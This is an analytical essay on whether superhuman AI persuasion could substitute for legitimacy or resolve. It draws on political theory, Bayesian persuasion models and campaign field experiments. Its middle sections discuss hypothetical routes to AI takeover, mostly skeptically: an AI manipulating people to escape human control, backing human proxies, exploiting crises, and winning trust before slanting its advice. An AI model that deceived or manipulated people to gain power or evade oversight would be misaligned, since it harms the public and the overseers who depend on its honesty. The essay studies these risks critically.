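# Could superhuman AI persuasion overcome a lack of legitimacy or resolve?

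## What persuasion is supposed to fix

Superhuman persuasion is the ability to change beliefs, attitudes or actions through communication more than the best human persuaders can under the same conditions. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) expect advanced systems to acquire it, and some of them conclude that whoever controlled such a system, or the system itself, could overcome obstacles that have often stopped actors with far more money and weapons than their opponents. A population may not accept the stronger side's rule, the stronger side's own citizens may tire of the fight, or the enemy may refuse to give in despite being outgunned. Each of these obstacles depends on what people believe or want, which is why persuasion looks like the tool for removing it. How much persuasion can do is partly a theoretical question but mostly an empirical one, with evidence from election campaigns,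 propaganda, wars and experiments with chatbots.

### The paradox of unrealized power

Actors with superior resources often fail to get the outcomes those resources seem to promise. In *Power Analysis and World Politics* (1979), the political scientist David Baldwin called this the paradox of unrealized power. His most prominent example was the American failure in Vietnam. That war also led Andrew Mack and, later, Ivan Arreguín-Toft to study why big states lose small wars.

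One common explanation blames the player. The strong side had what it needed and wasted it, through incompetence, bad luck or timidity. Ray Cline, a former deputy director for intelligence at the CIA, put this way of thinking into a formula in 1975:

P = (C + E + M) × (S + W)

P is perceived power, C is population and territory, E is economic capability, M is military capability, S is strategic purpose, and W is the will to pursue a national strategy. Because S and W multiply everything else, a country with vast armies but little will scores low. Cline gave the United States 35 units of power and the Soviet Union 67.5. If the formula were right, a technology that raised W at home would increase the power a country gets from the tanks and factories it already has.

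The other explanation is that the loser's resources didn't suit the contest. In Baldwin's image, the loser "had a great bridge hand but happened to be playing poker". Resources suit particular purposes and particular targets. Nuclear-armed bombers help to deter a nuclear attack, but they were no use for rescuing the *Pueblo* at short notice after North Korea seized the American ship in 1968. Some assets even become liabilities, since a candidate for mayor of New Haven who threatened the voters with nuclear attack would be sure to lose. No political resource converts from one use to another nearly as easily as money does.

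Baldwin preferred this second account, for reasons that bear directly on AI. He argued that blaming the player makes it too easy for analysts to excuse their own mistakes, because they can attribute any failure to a lack of skill or commitment, however badly they misjudged the resources. Blaming the player also draws attention away from the target. If a threat to beat someone fails because the victim is a masochist, delivering it better would not have helped. For Baldwin, power always depends on the relation between the strong actor's possessions and what the target values.

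That suggests a much more ambitious use for persuasion than strengthening the resolve of one's own side. An AI that could change what the target values would make its user's existing resources more effective against that target. But persuasion is itself a resource, so Baldwin's warning applies to it too. He expected information to be one of the more convertible political resources, but thought no political resource was nearly as convertible as money. Skill at persuading undecided voters may be useless against a guerrilla commander. And anyone who blames every failed propaganda campaign on a lack of skill, and expects AI to supply that skill, has a theory that no failure could count against.

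### Legitimacy

Legitimacy, in the sense that matters for this claim, is the belief among the governed that a ruler or political order has the right to be obeyed. The idea comes from the sociologist Max Weber. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), Weber traced this belief to tradition, faith in a leader's charisma or trust in the legality of the order, and thought it produced more stable behaviour than self-interest or habit. Philosophers also use the word normatively, to mean that the ruler actually has the right to be obeyed. A ruler who had engineered the subjects' beliefs could be legitimate in Weber's sense without having that right.

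The political theorist David Beetham argues that a power relationship is legitimate when it can be justified in terms of people's beliefs, not merely when people believe it is legitimate. If he is right, persuading people that a government deserves obedience is not enough to make it legitimate. The persuader would also have to make the government's conduct fit the standards people already hold, or change those standards.

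Afghanistan is a costly example of a government that lacked legitimacy. By mid-2021 the United States had appropriated about $145 billion for the country's reconstruction, and the government it supported fell to the Taliban in less than four months. The final report of the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction, SIGAR (2026), puts appropriations for Afghan security forces at nearly $90 billion. SIGAR's *Why the Afghan Government Collapsed* (2022) describes elections so discredited that turnout in the last one was an estimated 10 percent. Schools and clinics did little for the government's standing, partly because the Taliban took credit for them. The Taliban also had a simpler message, which was that they were fighting foreign occupiers, were less corrupt, and drew their authority from religion.

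But legitimacy was only part of one of the six causes that SIGAR identified. Others included the Afghan government's refusal to believe that the Americans would leave and its exclusion from the talks between the United States and the Taliban. Better persuasion might have helped with some of these problems, but it is hard to see how it would have replaced the departing American troops.

### Resolve

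Resolve is the willingness to keep pursuing a goal despite mounting losses. An attacker can be defeated because its own side has too little resolve or because the defender has a lot. Persuasion would need to target the attacker's side in the first case and the defender's in the second.

The American intervention in Somalia ended because of a lack of resolve at home. In the abstract for a talk at UC Santa Barbara, the political scientist Joshua Kertzer noted that the United States immediately halted its military operations there after 18 of its soldiers died in the Battle of Mogadishu. France had stayed in the First World War after the Battle of Verdun alone left nearly a third of a million of its soldiers killed, missing or wounded. The comparison is a little unfair, since France was fighting on its own soil. Still, no one had to endure more suffering than the Americans to make them leave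 Somalia. Keeping them there would have required persuading Washington and the American public.

Vietnam is the standard case of a defender's surplus of resolve. According to the research organisation RAND (2018), General William Westmoreland judged in 1967 that North Vietnam had reached the limit of the casualties it could sustain. A year later, North Vietnam launched the Tet Offensive, its largest of the war. Ho Chi Minh had said that he could lose ten men for every one he killed and still win. The people to persuade were in Hanoi, and they had already discounted the argument that their casualties were too high to keep fighting.

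David Segal, a military sociologist whom RAND interviewed, held that a nation's willingness to fight depends on the threat it perceives, its likelihood of victory and how long it thinks the war will last. At least two of those are beliefs that a message might change, but it is hard to know how far they would have to change. Kertzer stressed, in a talk summarised in SMA's *Resolve in International Politics* (2019), that resolve cannot be observed directly, and the other side's breaking point is hard to work out. Analysts therefore tend to infer resolve from the outcome and conclude that the loser lacked will because it lost, which is the reasoning Baldwin complained about.

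### Three routes

The claim about AI bundles together three jobs, and success at one would say little about the others.

Manufacturing consent means creating support for a ruler or policy by engineering the beliefs behind it. A government must persuade a large number of people, either convincing the population it governs that it has a right to obedience or convincing the home public that pays for a war that the goal is worth the sacrifice. People must keep believing this for as long as the rule or the war lasts, despite years of taxes, police stops and funerals. Opposition politicians, clergy, relatives and foreign broadcasters compete to influence them, and their daily experience may contradict the government's message. A government can silence some of its rivals, but then it is hard to tell how much of the support comes from persuasion and how much from censorship.

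Splitting the opposition requires persuading fewer people and changing their minds less. Rebel commanders, party leaders, officials and allies only have to believe that their partners are about to betray them, or that a separate deal is safer, even if they still dislike the ruler. This belief may only have to last for the weeks in which they could have acted together, though a ruler who wants to stay in power by divide and rule must keep renewing it. The persuader has to compete with the partners themselves, who may know one another well and can check a rumour with a phone call.

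Armies already try to break an adversary's will. RAND's *Will to Fight*, a companion study of military units, says the purpose of force is to "bend and break adversary will". To do this through communication, a persuader must convince the enemy government, or the soldiers and citizens it depends on, that fighting on is hopeless or worse than giving in. They must believe this until they lay down their arms, and for longer if they could take them up again. Of the three audiences, this one has the best reason for distrust, because it knows, or soon guesses, who gains if it believes the message. Its own commanders and press also contradict the message, and its war dead give it another reason to reject it.

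A strong side that is losing its resolve is an example of the first job, because its leaders have to manufacture consent at home even though the war is abroad.

### Persuasion, pressure and pretence

When people give way, communication is rarely the only cause. In *Manipulation in politics* (2021), the philosopher Robert Noggle treats manipulation as a form of power, a way of getting people to do what they were not at first inclined to do, and distinguishes it from persuasion, coercion and physical force. Philosophers disagree about exactly where to draw the lines between these. They have defined manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery and as pressure, and some doubt that any single definition will work, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018). Nagging and guilt trips are a problem for the popular view that manipulation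 is hidden influence, because victims can hardly miss them.

A rougher test is enough for judging what AI could do. Bribes and threats change what will happen to people if they comply or refuse, while persuasion and manipulation change what people think will happen or how much they care. The definition of superhuman persuasion includes both honest argument and manipulation, because both work through communication, but excludes bribery and coercion. Mixed cases are common in war. For example, when a leaflet tells soldiers that their position is hopeless, much of its effect comes from the guns that made it hopeless. The difference between manipulation and honest argument still matters morally, because many ethicists hold that manipulation undermines the validity of consent. Consent produced by manipulation might keep a ruler in office without giving them any right to it.

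People can also appear to consent when they don't. Acquiescence is compliance without belief, out of fear, habit or lack of an alternative, and a government can function on it for decades. Preference falsification goes further: people publicly express a view they don't privately hold, because of social or political pressure. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Timur Kuran (1989) used it to explain why revolutions surprise even their leaders. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Iranian monarchy ended, a CIA study found the Shah's position very secure. In the spring of 1978, Ayatollah Khomeini, who was leading the revolt, told close associates that the Shah would suppress it.

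In Kuran's model each person has a private preference x, running from 0 (for the government) to 1 (for the opposition), and expects the opposition to have a share S of public support. That person sides with the government in public as long as

f(1 − S) + N(1 − x) > F(S) + N(x)

The terms f and F are the rewards for being known to back the government or the opposition, and each grows with the size of its camp. N is the satisfaction of saying what one really thinks. When S is small, even people with a high x keep quiet. In a village of five, suppose one person will protest alone, two will join once two others are protesting, one will join once three are, and one will join once four are. The first person protests alone. But if one of the two who need two others becomes slightly less afraid and joins after the first, the rest follow in turn. All five then protest, though nobody's opinion of the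 government has changed.

Kuran treats people's private preferences (x) as fixed and explains changes in their public behavior by changes in the apparent size of the opposition (S). A persuader who manufactures consent tries to change x. It is easier to change S by making the opposition look small, but this leaves the regime as brittle as before.

Surveys can overstate trust in a government if respondents hide their real views. In the 2018 World Values Survey, 94.6 percent of Chinese respondents reported a great deal or quite a lot of trust in the national government. *Making the List* cites this figure alongside research on whether such answers are truthful. Researchers check with a list experiment. Half the respondents see three harmless statements, the other half see the same three plus a sensitive one, and everyone reports only how many they agree with. The difference between the two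 averages estimates the share who agree with the sensitive statement, without revealing any individual's answer. One such experiment in China, by Wenfang Tang, found a gap of only 4 percentage points between this estimate and direct answers. Later experiments found gaps several times larger, so researchers still dispute how much of the reported trust is real.

### How researchers measure persuasion

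A persuasion experiment needs a control group of comparable people who do not get the message. Researchers assign people to the two groups at random, so that the message is the only systematic difference between them. The persuasive effect is the gap between the groups' average responses afterwards.

When the outcome is a yes or no, such as a vote, the gap is measured in percentage points. *Political Persuasion in the Information Age* showed some participants TikTok clips about proposed legal amendments and showed a control group nothing. Those who saw only a critical clip were 6.6 percentage points more likely to submit comments. An effect of that size would, for example, raise the rate from 20 to 26.6 percent. Headline writers would tend to report this as an increase of a third because that number is larger.

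Studies use different attitude scales, so researchers often convert effects into standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers spread around the average. If answers on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25, an effect of 0.1 standard deviations is 2.5 points. If the answers follow a bell curve, that would move a person from the middle of the group to a position above about 54 percent of it.

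Preregistration means researchers publish their hypotheses and planned analysis before they see the results. Without it, a team that measures twenty attitudes can report only the one that changed.

The last convention, averaging over everyone assigned to a message whether or not they received it, matters most for anyone hoping to persuade a country. Suppose a campaign assigns 10,000 people to receive a visit, finds 3,000 of them at home and raises support among those 3,000 by 5 points. The average effect across all 10,000 is 1.5 points. Experiments that pay people to sit through a message mostly avoid this loss. A government addressing its subjects, or an army addressing enemy troops, has to count the people who never receive its message.

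## Theoretical arguments about how much power persuasion can give

In *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines far more intelligent than people, the philosopher Nick Bostrom made an influential argument that an AI could gain power through persuasion. He named six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world, including hacking, strategy and social manipulation. According to *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter on these superpowers, an AI could use social manipulation to escape human control, gain support and steer people towards the actions it preferred. One reader added in the discussion under the guide that social manipulation might make up for a lack of other abilities, because the AI could get human researchers to help it.

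Bostrom counted an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeded the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation, so an AI that was just more persuasive than any living politician would not qualify. An AI that did qualify could presumably win over almost any population, but that is close to true by definition. It leaves open whether such an ability can exist and whether a smaller advantage would be enough.

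The computer scientist Ernest Davis questioned whether greater intelligence necessarily brings greater power. Bostrom had argued that a fairly small improvement in mental abilities let humans dominate other animals. Davis replied that much larger increases in brain size earlier in evolution had no such effect. He suggested that a superintelligent machine might be to people what an elephant is to mice, much cleverer but unable to get them to do what it wants.

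In an October 2023 post reproduced in the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI*, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicted that AI would reach superhuman persuasion well before superhuman general intelligence, and said this might have "some very strange outcomes". He gave no reasons and did not describe the outcomes. Two years later, in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, he was more worried about AI persuading people by accident than about a deliberate takeover.

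### Leaders, proxies and crises

More recently, a contributor to the online forum LessWrong argued that slightly superhuman persuasion would be enough. Napoleon Bonaparte, Lenin and Hitler rose from modest positions to control of great states, largely by winning people over, so an AI at least as capable could do the same. It would not need to rule in its own name, because it could back many ambitious people at once and put more effort behind those who made progress. It could also wait for a crisis, as Lenin did through years of failure, or help to cause one. The contributor argues that a 20th-century dictator's power would be sufficient because such rulers could order their subjects to build whatever weapons and factories they needed.

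The historical step is weaker than it looks, because although all three men were persuasive, none of them took power by persuasion alone. Bonaparte's soldiers cleared the legislature in 1799. The Bolsheviks won about a quarter of the vote in the election of November 1917 and dispersed the resulting assembly by force. Hitler's party never won more than 37 percent in a free national election, and he became chancellor because a few conservative politicians persuaded President Hindenburg to appoint him. These careers suggest that a persuader needs a committed minority, some armed men and a few well-placed allies, but not necessarily a majority.

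Evidence from successful dictators also has a selection problem. If 1,000 equally brilliant speakers tried to seize a country and three succeeded, a historian who studied only those three might conclude that brilliant speakers can take over countries, even though 997 failed. The LessWrong contributor accepts that most people with such ambitions fail, but replies that ruthless ambition is far more common among dictators than in the general public, which suggests that they succeeded by design. But hardly anyone becomes a dictator without trying, so this comparison only shows that trying is necessary. Measuring how much persuasive skill adds would require comparing the winners with the ambitious people who lost.

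Backing many proxies could help make up for a low success rate, but their chances of success would not be independent. If they were, 1,000 proxies with a 0.3 percent chance each would give a 95 percent chance of at least one success. But proxies in the same country would compete for the same job, and the exposure of one could discredit the rest. If takeovers of stable countries rarely succeed, whoever attempts them, most of the proxies would fail for the same reason.

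A proxy also has to stay loyal after it succeeds. Franz von Papen helped make Hitler chancellor, mistakenly believing that conservatives could control him. An AI would need to keep persuading its proxy even after the proxy had an army and no longer needed the AI's help. The Spanish conquistadors, another common precedent, did not depend entirely on their local allies because they also had their own soldiers.

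Crises create openings for everyone, so an AI that waited for a crisis would compete with generals, established parties and perhaps other AIs. Waiting would help only if its operators kept it running and no better system replaced it in the meantime.

Alex Kastner, a contributor to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has written a scenario in which a superintelligent AI helps the chief executive of an AI company rise politically. Kastner tentatively thinks the AI might not need more political skill than the best humans have, if it also knew what every important person wanted and could coordinate its influence over all of them. He also stresses that the executive starts with power and prestige. The AI's advantage therefore comes mostly from information, access and the executive's position, and much less from being able to say things no human could think of. This makes the scenario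 more plausible, but also makes it a weaker claim about the power of persuasion.

### Why society might resist

The LessWrong contributor developed his argument in a debate with a friend, who held that there is mostly "an efficient market for power". In an efficient financial market, traders quickly buy anything obviously underpriced, so easy profits disappear. On this view, if a new kind of speech or propaganda could easily win control of a country, ambitious people would already be using it and their opponents would have learned to counter it. Unlike software, which stays vulnerable until someone patches it, people notice strange events, talk about them and push back.

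The analogy is limited because markets are efficient only relative to their traders' abilities. A trader with much better information can make money until others catch up. An AI with a new method of influence might have a similar temporary advantage, and the outcome would depend on whether it could use it to gain lasting power, such as control of the police, before society adapted. Pressure also doesn't always produce resistance. When one guest urges another to drink, others may join in, and each additional person makes refusal harder. Kuran's model of revolutions describes a similar process.

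A government's rivals would also have persuasive AI, and if both sides' systems are equally good, much of the effect may cancel out. This is a good reason to doubt that persuasive AI would always favour whoever used it first, but it assumes that both sides can reach the same people. A government that controls the television stations, or the only chatbot that citizens may use, can try to persuade them without giving its opponents an equal chance to do so.

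People can also protect themselves by checking what others tell them, which the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier and his colleagues call epistemic vigilance. They compare a message with what they already believe, and they consider whether its source is competent and honest. Mercier and his colleagues argue that this vigilance evolved because speakers would exploit listeners who believed everything, and those listeners would do better to stop listening. In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), Mercier argues that people are much less gullible than most of us think, and that mass persuasion succeeds mainly when it tells people things they were already inclined to accept.

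Vigilance depends on clues, and AI makes some of them less reliable. A long, careful letter from a person is a sign of effort, but a chatbot can write one with almost none. An AI could also pass people's checks by giving honest advice for years. For this reason, *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive*, another forum essay, rejects the comparison to a salesman. It predicts that trusting the AI will usually be in people's interest, and that they will struggle to notice the few occasions when its advice is slanted. Someone who judges advisers by their record would then trust the AI more.

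A frightened public could ignore clever arguments altogether. That would make it harder to manufacture consent, but people would also lose good advice. It might even help a ruler who wanted to split the opposition, since rebels who distrust every message will struggle to coordinate.

### Is there a ceiling?

Some sceptics think that humans are already close to the limit of persuasive ability. Persuasion has always affected people's chances of finding mates and allies, whereas skill at advanced mathematics has not, so evolution should have left much less room for improvement in persuasion than in mathematics. Even the most famous politicians also usually rose to power only once, in circumstances that suited them, so it is hard to know how far skill alone could reproduce their success.

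Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more precise version of this argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Machines far surpass people at chess because speed matters in chess. They argue that in many other tasks, most of the remaining error comes from chance, which no amount of intelligence can remove. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

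The evolutionary argument supports a ceiling on what a human body and brain can do in conversation, but it gives little reason to expect the same ceiling for a system that can hold a million conversations at once, remember them all and look up a fact in a second. Evolution also improved listeners' defences against the persuaders they met, who were other humans. Experiments have ruled out the strictest version of the ceiling. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, describes tests in which AI out-persuaded elite debaters and professional canvassers, mainly by supplying more information faster. These tests don't settle Narayanan and Kapoor's narrower prediction, because someone who changes their mind about a policy in an experiment gives up nothing.

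Another reply is that a persuader seldom has to make people act against their interests. It can look for actions that benefit both sides and describe them truthfully. One forum writer's example is Lyndon Johnson, who became the Democratic leader in the US Senate when the post had little formal power. Johnson learned what each senator wanted and arranged exchanges of committee seats, votes and campaign money. Many senators who disliked him still found it worthwhile to cooperate. An AI could search for such deals among far more people. Each person might gain from their deal but still wish the AI had not become so powerful. Anyone who refused, though, would lose the benefit and barely slow the AI down.

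This stretches the word persuasion, since offering someone a committee seat is bargaining. The AI's communication adds knowledge of who would accept which offer, but the AI would still need something to offer, either its own or someone else's. A guerrilla who wants the foreign army to leave may not want anything the army can give.

### One person or a million

It is easier to predict how many people in a crowd will change their minds than whether a particular person will. Suppose a message has a 5 percent chance of persuading each person, independently of the others. It will persuade about 50,000 out of a million people, and the total will rarely differ from that by more than a few hundred. The same message will probably fail to persuade one particular general.

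A persuader who needs recruits but doesn't care who they are can succeed with a weak message and a large audience, as fraudsters do. But splitting an opposition or breaking an enemy's will may require the agreement of particular people, and a message that 95 percent of people refuse is much less likely to win them over.

A persuader can learn more about one person than about a crowd. A speech has to use the same words for everyone, so politicians often choose vague ones. In a private conversation, the persuader can discover what the listener cares about and drop an argument that isn't working. Some forum writers therefore expect AI to bring large gains in individual persuasion but small ones in mass persuasion, where campaigners can already learn most of what they can use from a few general facts about public opinion. Chatbots blur this distinction because they can hold a separate conversation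 with each member of a mass audience.

The arithmetic also assumes that people react independently, and in politics they often don't. They talk to one another, watch the same news and worry about the same food prices. A scandal can move a whole population at once, and averaging over more people doesn't remove the uncertainty this creates. A persuader might therefore predict the average effect of a message quite accurately on an ordinary day and still be wrong about whether a government will survive a revolution.

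### A mathematical limit

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) work out exactly how far a sender can sway one kind of receiver when he wants her to take some action. The receiver is a rational Bayesian, meaning that she revises her beliefs by as much as the evidence warrants, and she knows that the sender has chosen the evidence for his own benefit.

Their example is a prosecutor who wants a conviction. The judge initially thinks the defendant is 30 percent likely to be guilty, and will convict if that probability reaches 50 percent. With no investigation, she always acquits. An investigation that revealed the whole truth would lead her to convict 30 percent of the time. The prosecutor can do better by choosing tests that incriminate every guilty defendant and three-sevenths of innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, the tests incriminate all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the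 70 who are innocent. The judge knows that half of the incriminated defendants are guilty, which is just enough for her to convict. She therefore convicts 60 percent of the time, even though she knows how the prosecutor chose the tests.

The same calculation applies to a ruler. Suppose people support a ruler only if they think the ruler is at least 50 percent likely to be competent, and they initially put the chance at 30 percent. The ruler can set up an inspection that every competent ruler passes and that incompetent ones pass three-sevenths of the time. At best, this wins support 60 percent of the time.

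The limit follows from one property of rational belief, which is that evidence cannot be expected to move it in a particular direction. Good news must be balanced by the possibility of bad news, so that the average of the beliefs people might end up with equals the belief they started with. Let p be the starting belief, t the belief needed for support, and q the probability of winning support. Since people hold a belief of at least t whenever they give support, the average must be at least q × t. It must also equal p. Therefore, when p is below t,

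q ≤ p / t

With p at 0.3 and t at 0.5, the limit, p/t, is 0.6. If people start with p at only 0.05, the limit falls to 0.1, so a deeply distrusted ruler has little to gain from even the best signal. Because the sender's intelligence does not appear in the formula, a superhuman persuader could do no better with this audience than a human who had found the best signal.

These percentages are averages over rulers whose competence nobody knows yet. In the example, a competent ruler always wins support because their inspection result is always favourable. An incompetent ruler wins support 43 percent of the time if people initially see a 30 percent chance that the ruler is competent, and about 5 percent of the time if they initially see a 5 percent chance.

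The support is also fragile, because a favourable inspection leaves people only just willing to support the ruler, and a little bad news from a rival would be enough to lose their support. If people's belief starts at 30 percent, a ruler who aims for 60 percent to leave a margin of safety could win support at most half the time.

Private messages can help a ruler who needs only a bare majority, provided that people don't compare notes and each person decides on the basis of their own belief. When the ruler is competent, everyone receives good news. When the ruler is incompetent, six times out of seven a randomly chosen half of the population receives good news and the rest receive bad news. Each person who hears good news is still right to believe that competence is 50 percent likely, but the ruler now wins the support of about half the population or more 90 percent of the time. The average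 share of supporters is still 60 percent, but the ruler no longer sends good news to people whose support isn't needed. If people initially think competence is only 5 percent likely, the same method works only 15 percent of the time. It would fail if neighbours compared their messages, which gives a ruler good reason to prefer private chatbots to public broadcasts.

### How a persuader might escape the limit

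In the basic model, the sender cannot hide or distort the result of an inspection. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the sender would do no better if it could, or with any other form of communication with the same rational audience, because people who expect lies discount what they hear.

The assumption that people know how the sender chose the evidence is much easier to violate. Suppose people believe that independent inspectors pass 90 percent of competent rulers and 10 percent of incompetent ones. If they initially see a 5 percent chance that their ruler is competent, one favourable report should raise it to 32 percent, and a second to 81 percent. If the ruler secretly wrote both reports, people have reasoned correctly from a false premise, and the limit no longer holds. The most obvious way an AI could exceed the limit is by producing many apparently independent experts, witnesses and neighbours.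 This works until people find out, and they may then distrust real inspectors as well.

People may also be less rational than the model assumes. They may count one rumour several times because they heard it from several friends, or remember a frightening story better than a dull statistic. Reports of "AI psychosis", in which chatbots appear to feed users' delusions, suggest that some people's beliefs can move very far from the evidence. A superhuman persuader might find such errors more reliably than a human. But irrational people are not always easier to persuade, since some ignore good evidence too.

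The model also assumes that the sender and the audience begin with the same beliefs and agree on what the evidence means. But a favourable report from a foreign-funded inspector may convince one villager that the government is honest and another that the inspector is corrupt. Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia show in *Change My View* (2026) how the same evidence can rationally move people's beliefs further apart when their background assumptions differ. To persuade the second villager, an AI would first have to change what he believes about inspectors. This could be a route to persuasion that the simple model leaves out, but it also gives the AI more to do.

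Lowering t, the chance of competence that people require before they support a ruler, would help a ruler as much as raising p, the chance they initially assign. If people came to support any ruler with at least a 10 percent chance of being competent, a ruler who started at 5 percent could win their support half the time. Threats could lower t by making opposition dangerous, though the result would be acquiescence. A ruler could also lower t by convincing people that the alternative was worse, but the same kind of limit applies to a rational audience's beliefs about the opposition.

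### Refusals that rest on values

Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the sender can change the receiver's beliefs but not her preferences. Someone might refuse to obey a ruler installed by a foreign army even if she were certain that the ruler was competent. No value of t describes her, because no belief about competence would make her obey. Even the best inspection would not change her decision, so the 60 percent limit does not apply to her.

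The model also doesn't rule out a change in her values. People convert to new religions and abandon old loyalties, but the model doesn't explain how. The LessWrong contributor concedes that adults' existing beliefs are hard to replace, and suggests that an AI could target children instead, as religions have. Even if that worked, it would take decades, which is longer than most occupations last.

Some refusals that sound like matters of principle rest partly on factual beliefs. A man who says he will never accept foreign rule may expect the foreigners to take his land, and he might reconsider if they plainly didn't. Another man may say the same thing and mean that he would refuse whatever they did. A persuader would have to find out which kind of refusal it was dealing with.

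## Field experiments on human political campaigns

Election campaigns are the best-measured attempts to persuade whole populations. Scepticism about their effects dates from the American presidential election of 1940, when the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld and his colleagues interviewed 600 residents of Erie County, Ohio, up to seven times between May and November. Only about 8 percent switched from one party's candidate to the other's. For many more, the campaign strengthened a choice they had already made. Joseph Klapper's *The Effects of Mass Communication* (1960) reviewed the research on mass media and concluded that the media usually reinforce people's views, because family, friends and existing loyalties affect what people notice and accept. Scholars came to use the term "minimal effects" for the idea that political campaigns usually change few people's views or votes.

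Lazarsfeld had no control group, so he could not tell how the 600 residents he studied would have voted without a campaign. Perhaps both parties persuaded many people and the effects cancelled out. Most later reviewers rejected the view that campaigns have minimal effects, but randomised experiments have since revived it.

### Visits, calls and letters

In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) combined 40 earlier studies of American campaigns with nine of their own. In the earlier studies, contacting people in the last two months before a general election changed their choice of candidate by an average of 0.13 percentage points, or about one person in 800. On the most optimistic reading of the evidence, it changed the choice of one in 175. Where possible, Kalla and Broockman counted only the people the campaign actually reached,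 so the average effect across everyone it tried to reach would be even smaller.

The researchers ran their own experiments with Working America, a labour organisation, which first invited voters by mail to take online surveys on many topics. Canvassers then visited these voters and gave some, chosen at random, a case for a candidate and the others a placebo message. To make the case, canvassers asked which issue mattered most to the voter and explained how the candidates' records related to it. Follow-up surveys compared the people in each group who had come to the door. These experiments showed no measurable effect in the last two months of the 2016 campaign.

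The canvassers were probably not to blame, because the same organisation did well elsewhere. In the 2015 Democratic primary for mayor of Philadelphia, it raised support for its candidate by about 11 points, and in North Carolina in 2016 it raised turnout by almost 2 points. As Baldwin would have expected, the skills that worked in those contests had almost no effect in another.

The earlier studies show how much the type of election and the timing matter:

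| Election and timing | Average effect (percentage points) | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| General election, contact in the last two months | 0.13 | −0.29 to 0.55 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured at once | 2.13 | −0.20 to 4.45 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured later | −0.59 | −2.52 to 1.35 |
| Ballot measures | 3.23 | 1.44 to 5.03 |
| Primaries | 4.51 | −1.40 to 10.42 |

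When a range includes zero, there may be no effect. The average for primaries is especially uncertain because it comes from seven estimates that run from 0.4 to 42 points.

### Advertising

A small average effect could hide large effects on some people, or from a few unusually persuasive messages. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck tested for this in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*. They repeated an experiment in 29 weeks of the 2016 presidential campaign, showing about 34,000 Americans either real campaign ads or a placebo ad for car insurance. Across 59 experiments on 49 ads, the average ad moved opinions of a candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. It moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, too little to distinguish from zero. Attack ads worked about as well as positive ones, and residents of swing states responded much like everyone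 else.

The same experiments show how selective publication could mislead readers. If journals had published only the statistically significant results on candidates' popularity, readers would have seen one large success and three advertisements that apparently backfired. Theorists could then have invented reasons for a difference that chance would explain.

Campaigns also test their own advertisements. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) uses a complete archive of these tests from Swayable, a company that runs them, covering 617 advertisements by 51 campaigns, mostly Democratic, and more than 500,000 respondents. The average advertisement changed respondents' immediate choice by 2.3 points in the 2018 races, and in 2020 by 1.2 points in races below the presidential level and 0.8 points in the presidential race. Hewitt and his colleagues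 expect much smaller effects outside a survey, because people can look away and have time to forget.

Some advertisements were more persuasive than others, but neither academic theories nor campaigners' rules of thumb were good at predicting which. Features associated with success in 2018 often were not in 2020. Testing was therefore valuable, and simulations suggested that campaigns should spend more than 10 percent of their media budgets on it. The possible gains were still small. In the 2020 presidential race, the standard deviation of the advertisements' true effects was 0.3 points, so even an advertisement two standard deviations better than average would have persuaded only about 1.4 percent of its viewers. An AI that only picked the best human-made advertisements could not gain much more than that, but the archive doesn't show how much an AI could gain from advertisements that no human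 thought of making.

One pollster complained that experiments like these expose people to too little campaigning to reveal its effects. *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) tested much heavier exposure. Acronym, a left-leaning organisation, spent $8.9 million over eight months on social media advertisements against Donald Trump and for Joe Biden in five swing states. Its advertisements appeared an average of 754 times to each person in the treatment group. Turnout did not change on average. It rose by 0.4 percentage points among people who leaned towards Biden and fell by 0.3 among those who leaned towards Trump. The researchers knew who had voted but not for whom, so they could not measure how many people changed sides.

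In *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (March 2026), Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues reported an experiment with nearly 63,000 participating users. For six weeks before the 2020 election, they removed all political advertisements from some participants' feeds. They detected no effect on political knowledge, turnout or opinions of Trump, and could rule out an effect on opinions of Trump larger than 0.024 standard deviations. However, participants could still see political advertisements on television and remember what they had learned from earlier ones.

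Such small effects can still be worth the cost to a campaign, even if a survey can't detect them. In its brief on this study, the Cato Institute put the gain at no more than 30 net votes per $1,000 of additional spending, compared with about 6 for television.

### Why voters are hard to move

Kalla and Broockman's explanation centers on party loyalty. By the end of a general election, most voters know which candidate belongs to their party, and they usually agree with that party on the issues they have opinions about. A canvasser who tells a Republican about the Republican candidate's policies therefore tends to give that voter another reason to vote Republican. Voters don't have this party cue in primaries and ballot measures, and campaigns had larger effects there even when the contest was close.

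Rival messages also matter, because they reach voters before the experiment does. By election day, voters have already heard most of the arguments they care to remember, so one more visit adds little. Opponents cannot cancel out an experimental leaflet by sending their own to the same houses, as critics of the early research supposed, because they do not know which houses the experimenters chose. Kalla and Broockman acknowledge that most of these experiments measured a single extra contact, and that many effects too small to detect could add up.

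Many people also pay little attention to politics, and campaigns often don't try to reach them. Half of the Facebook users in Allcott and colleagues' control group saw at most about nine political advertisements a week. Parties showed their presidential advertisements mainly to their own supporters, often to ask for money, and independents saw the fewest. But inattention cannot explain why people who talked to a canvasser at their door didn't change their votes.

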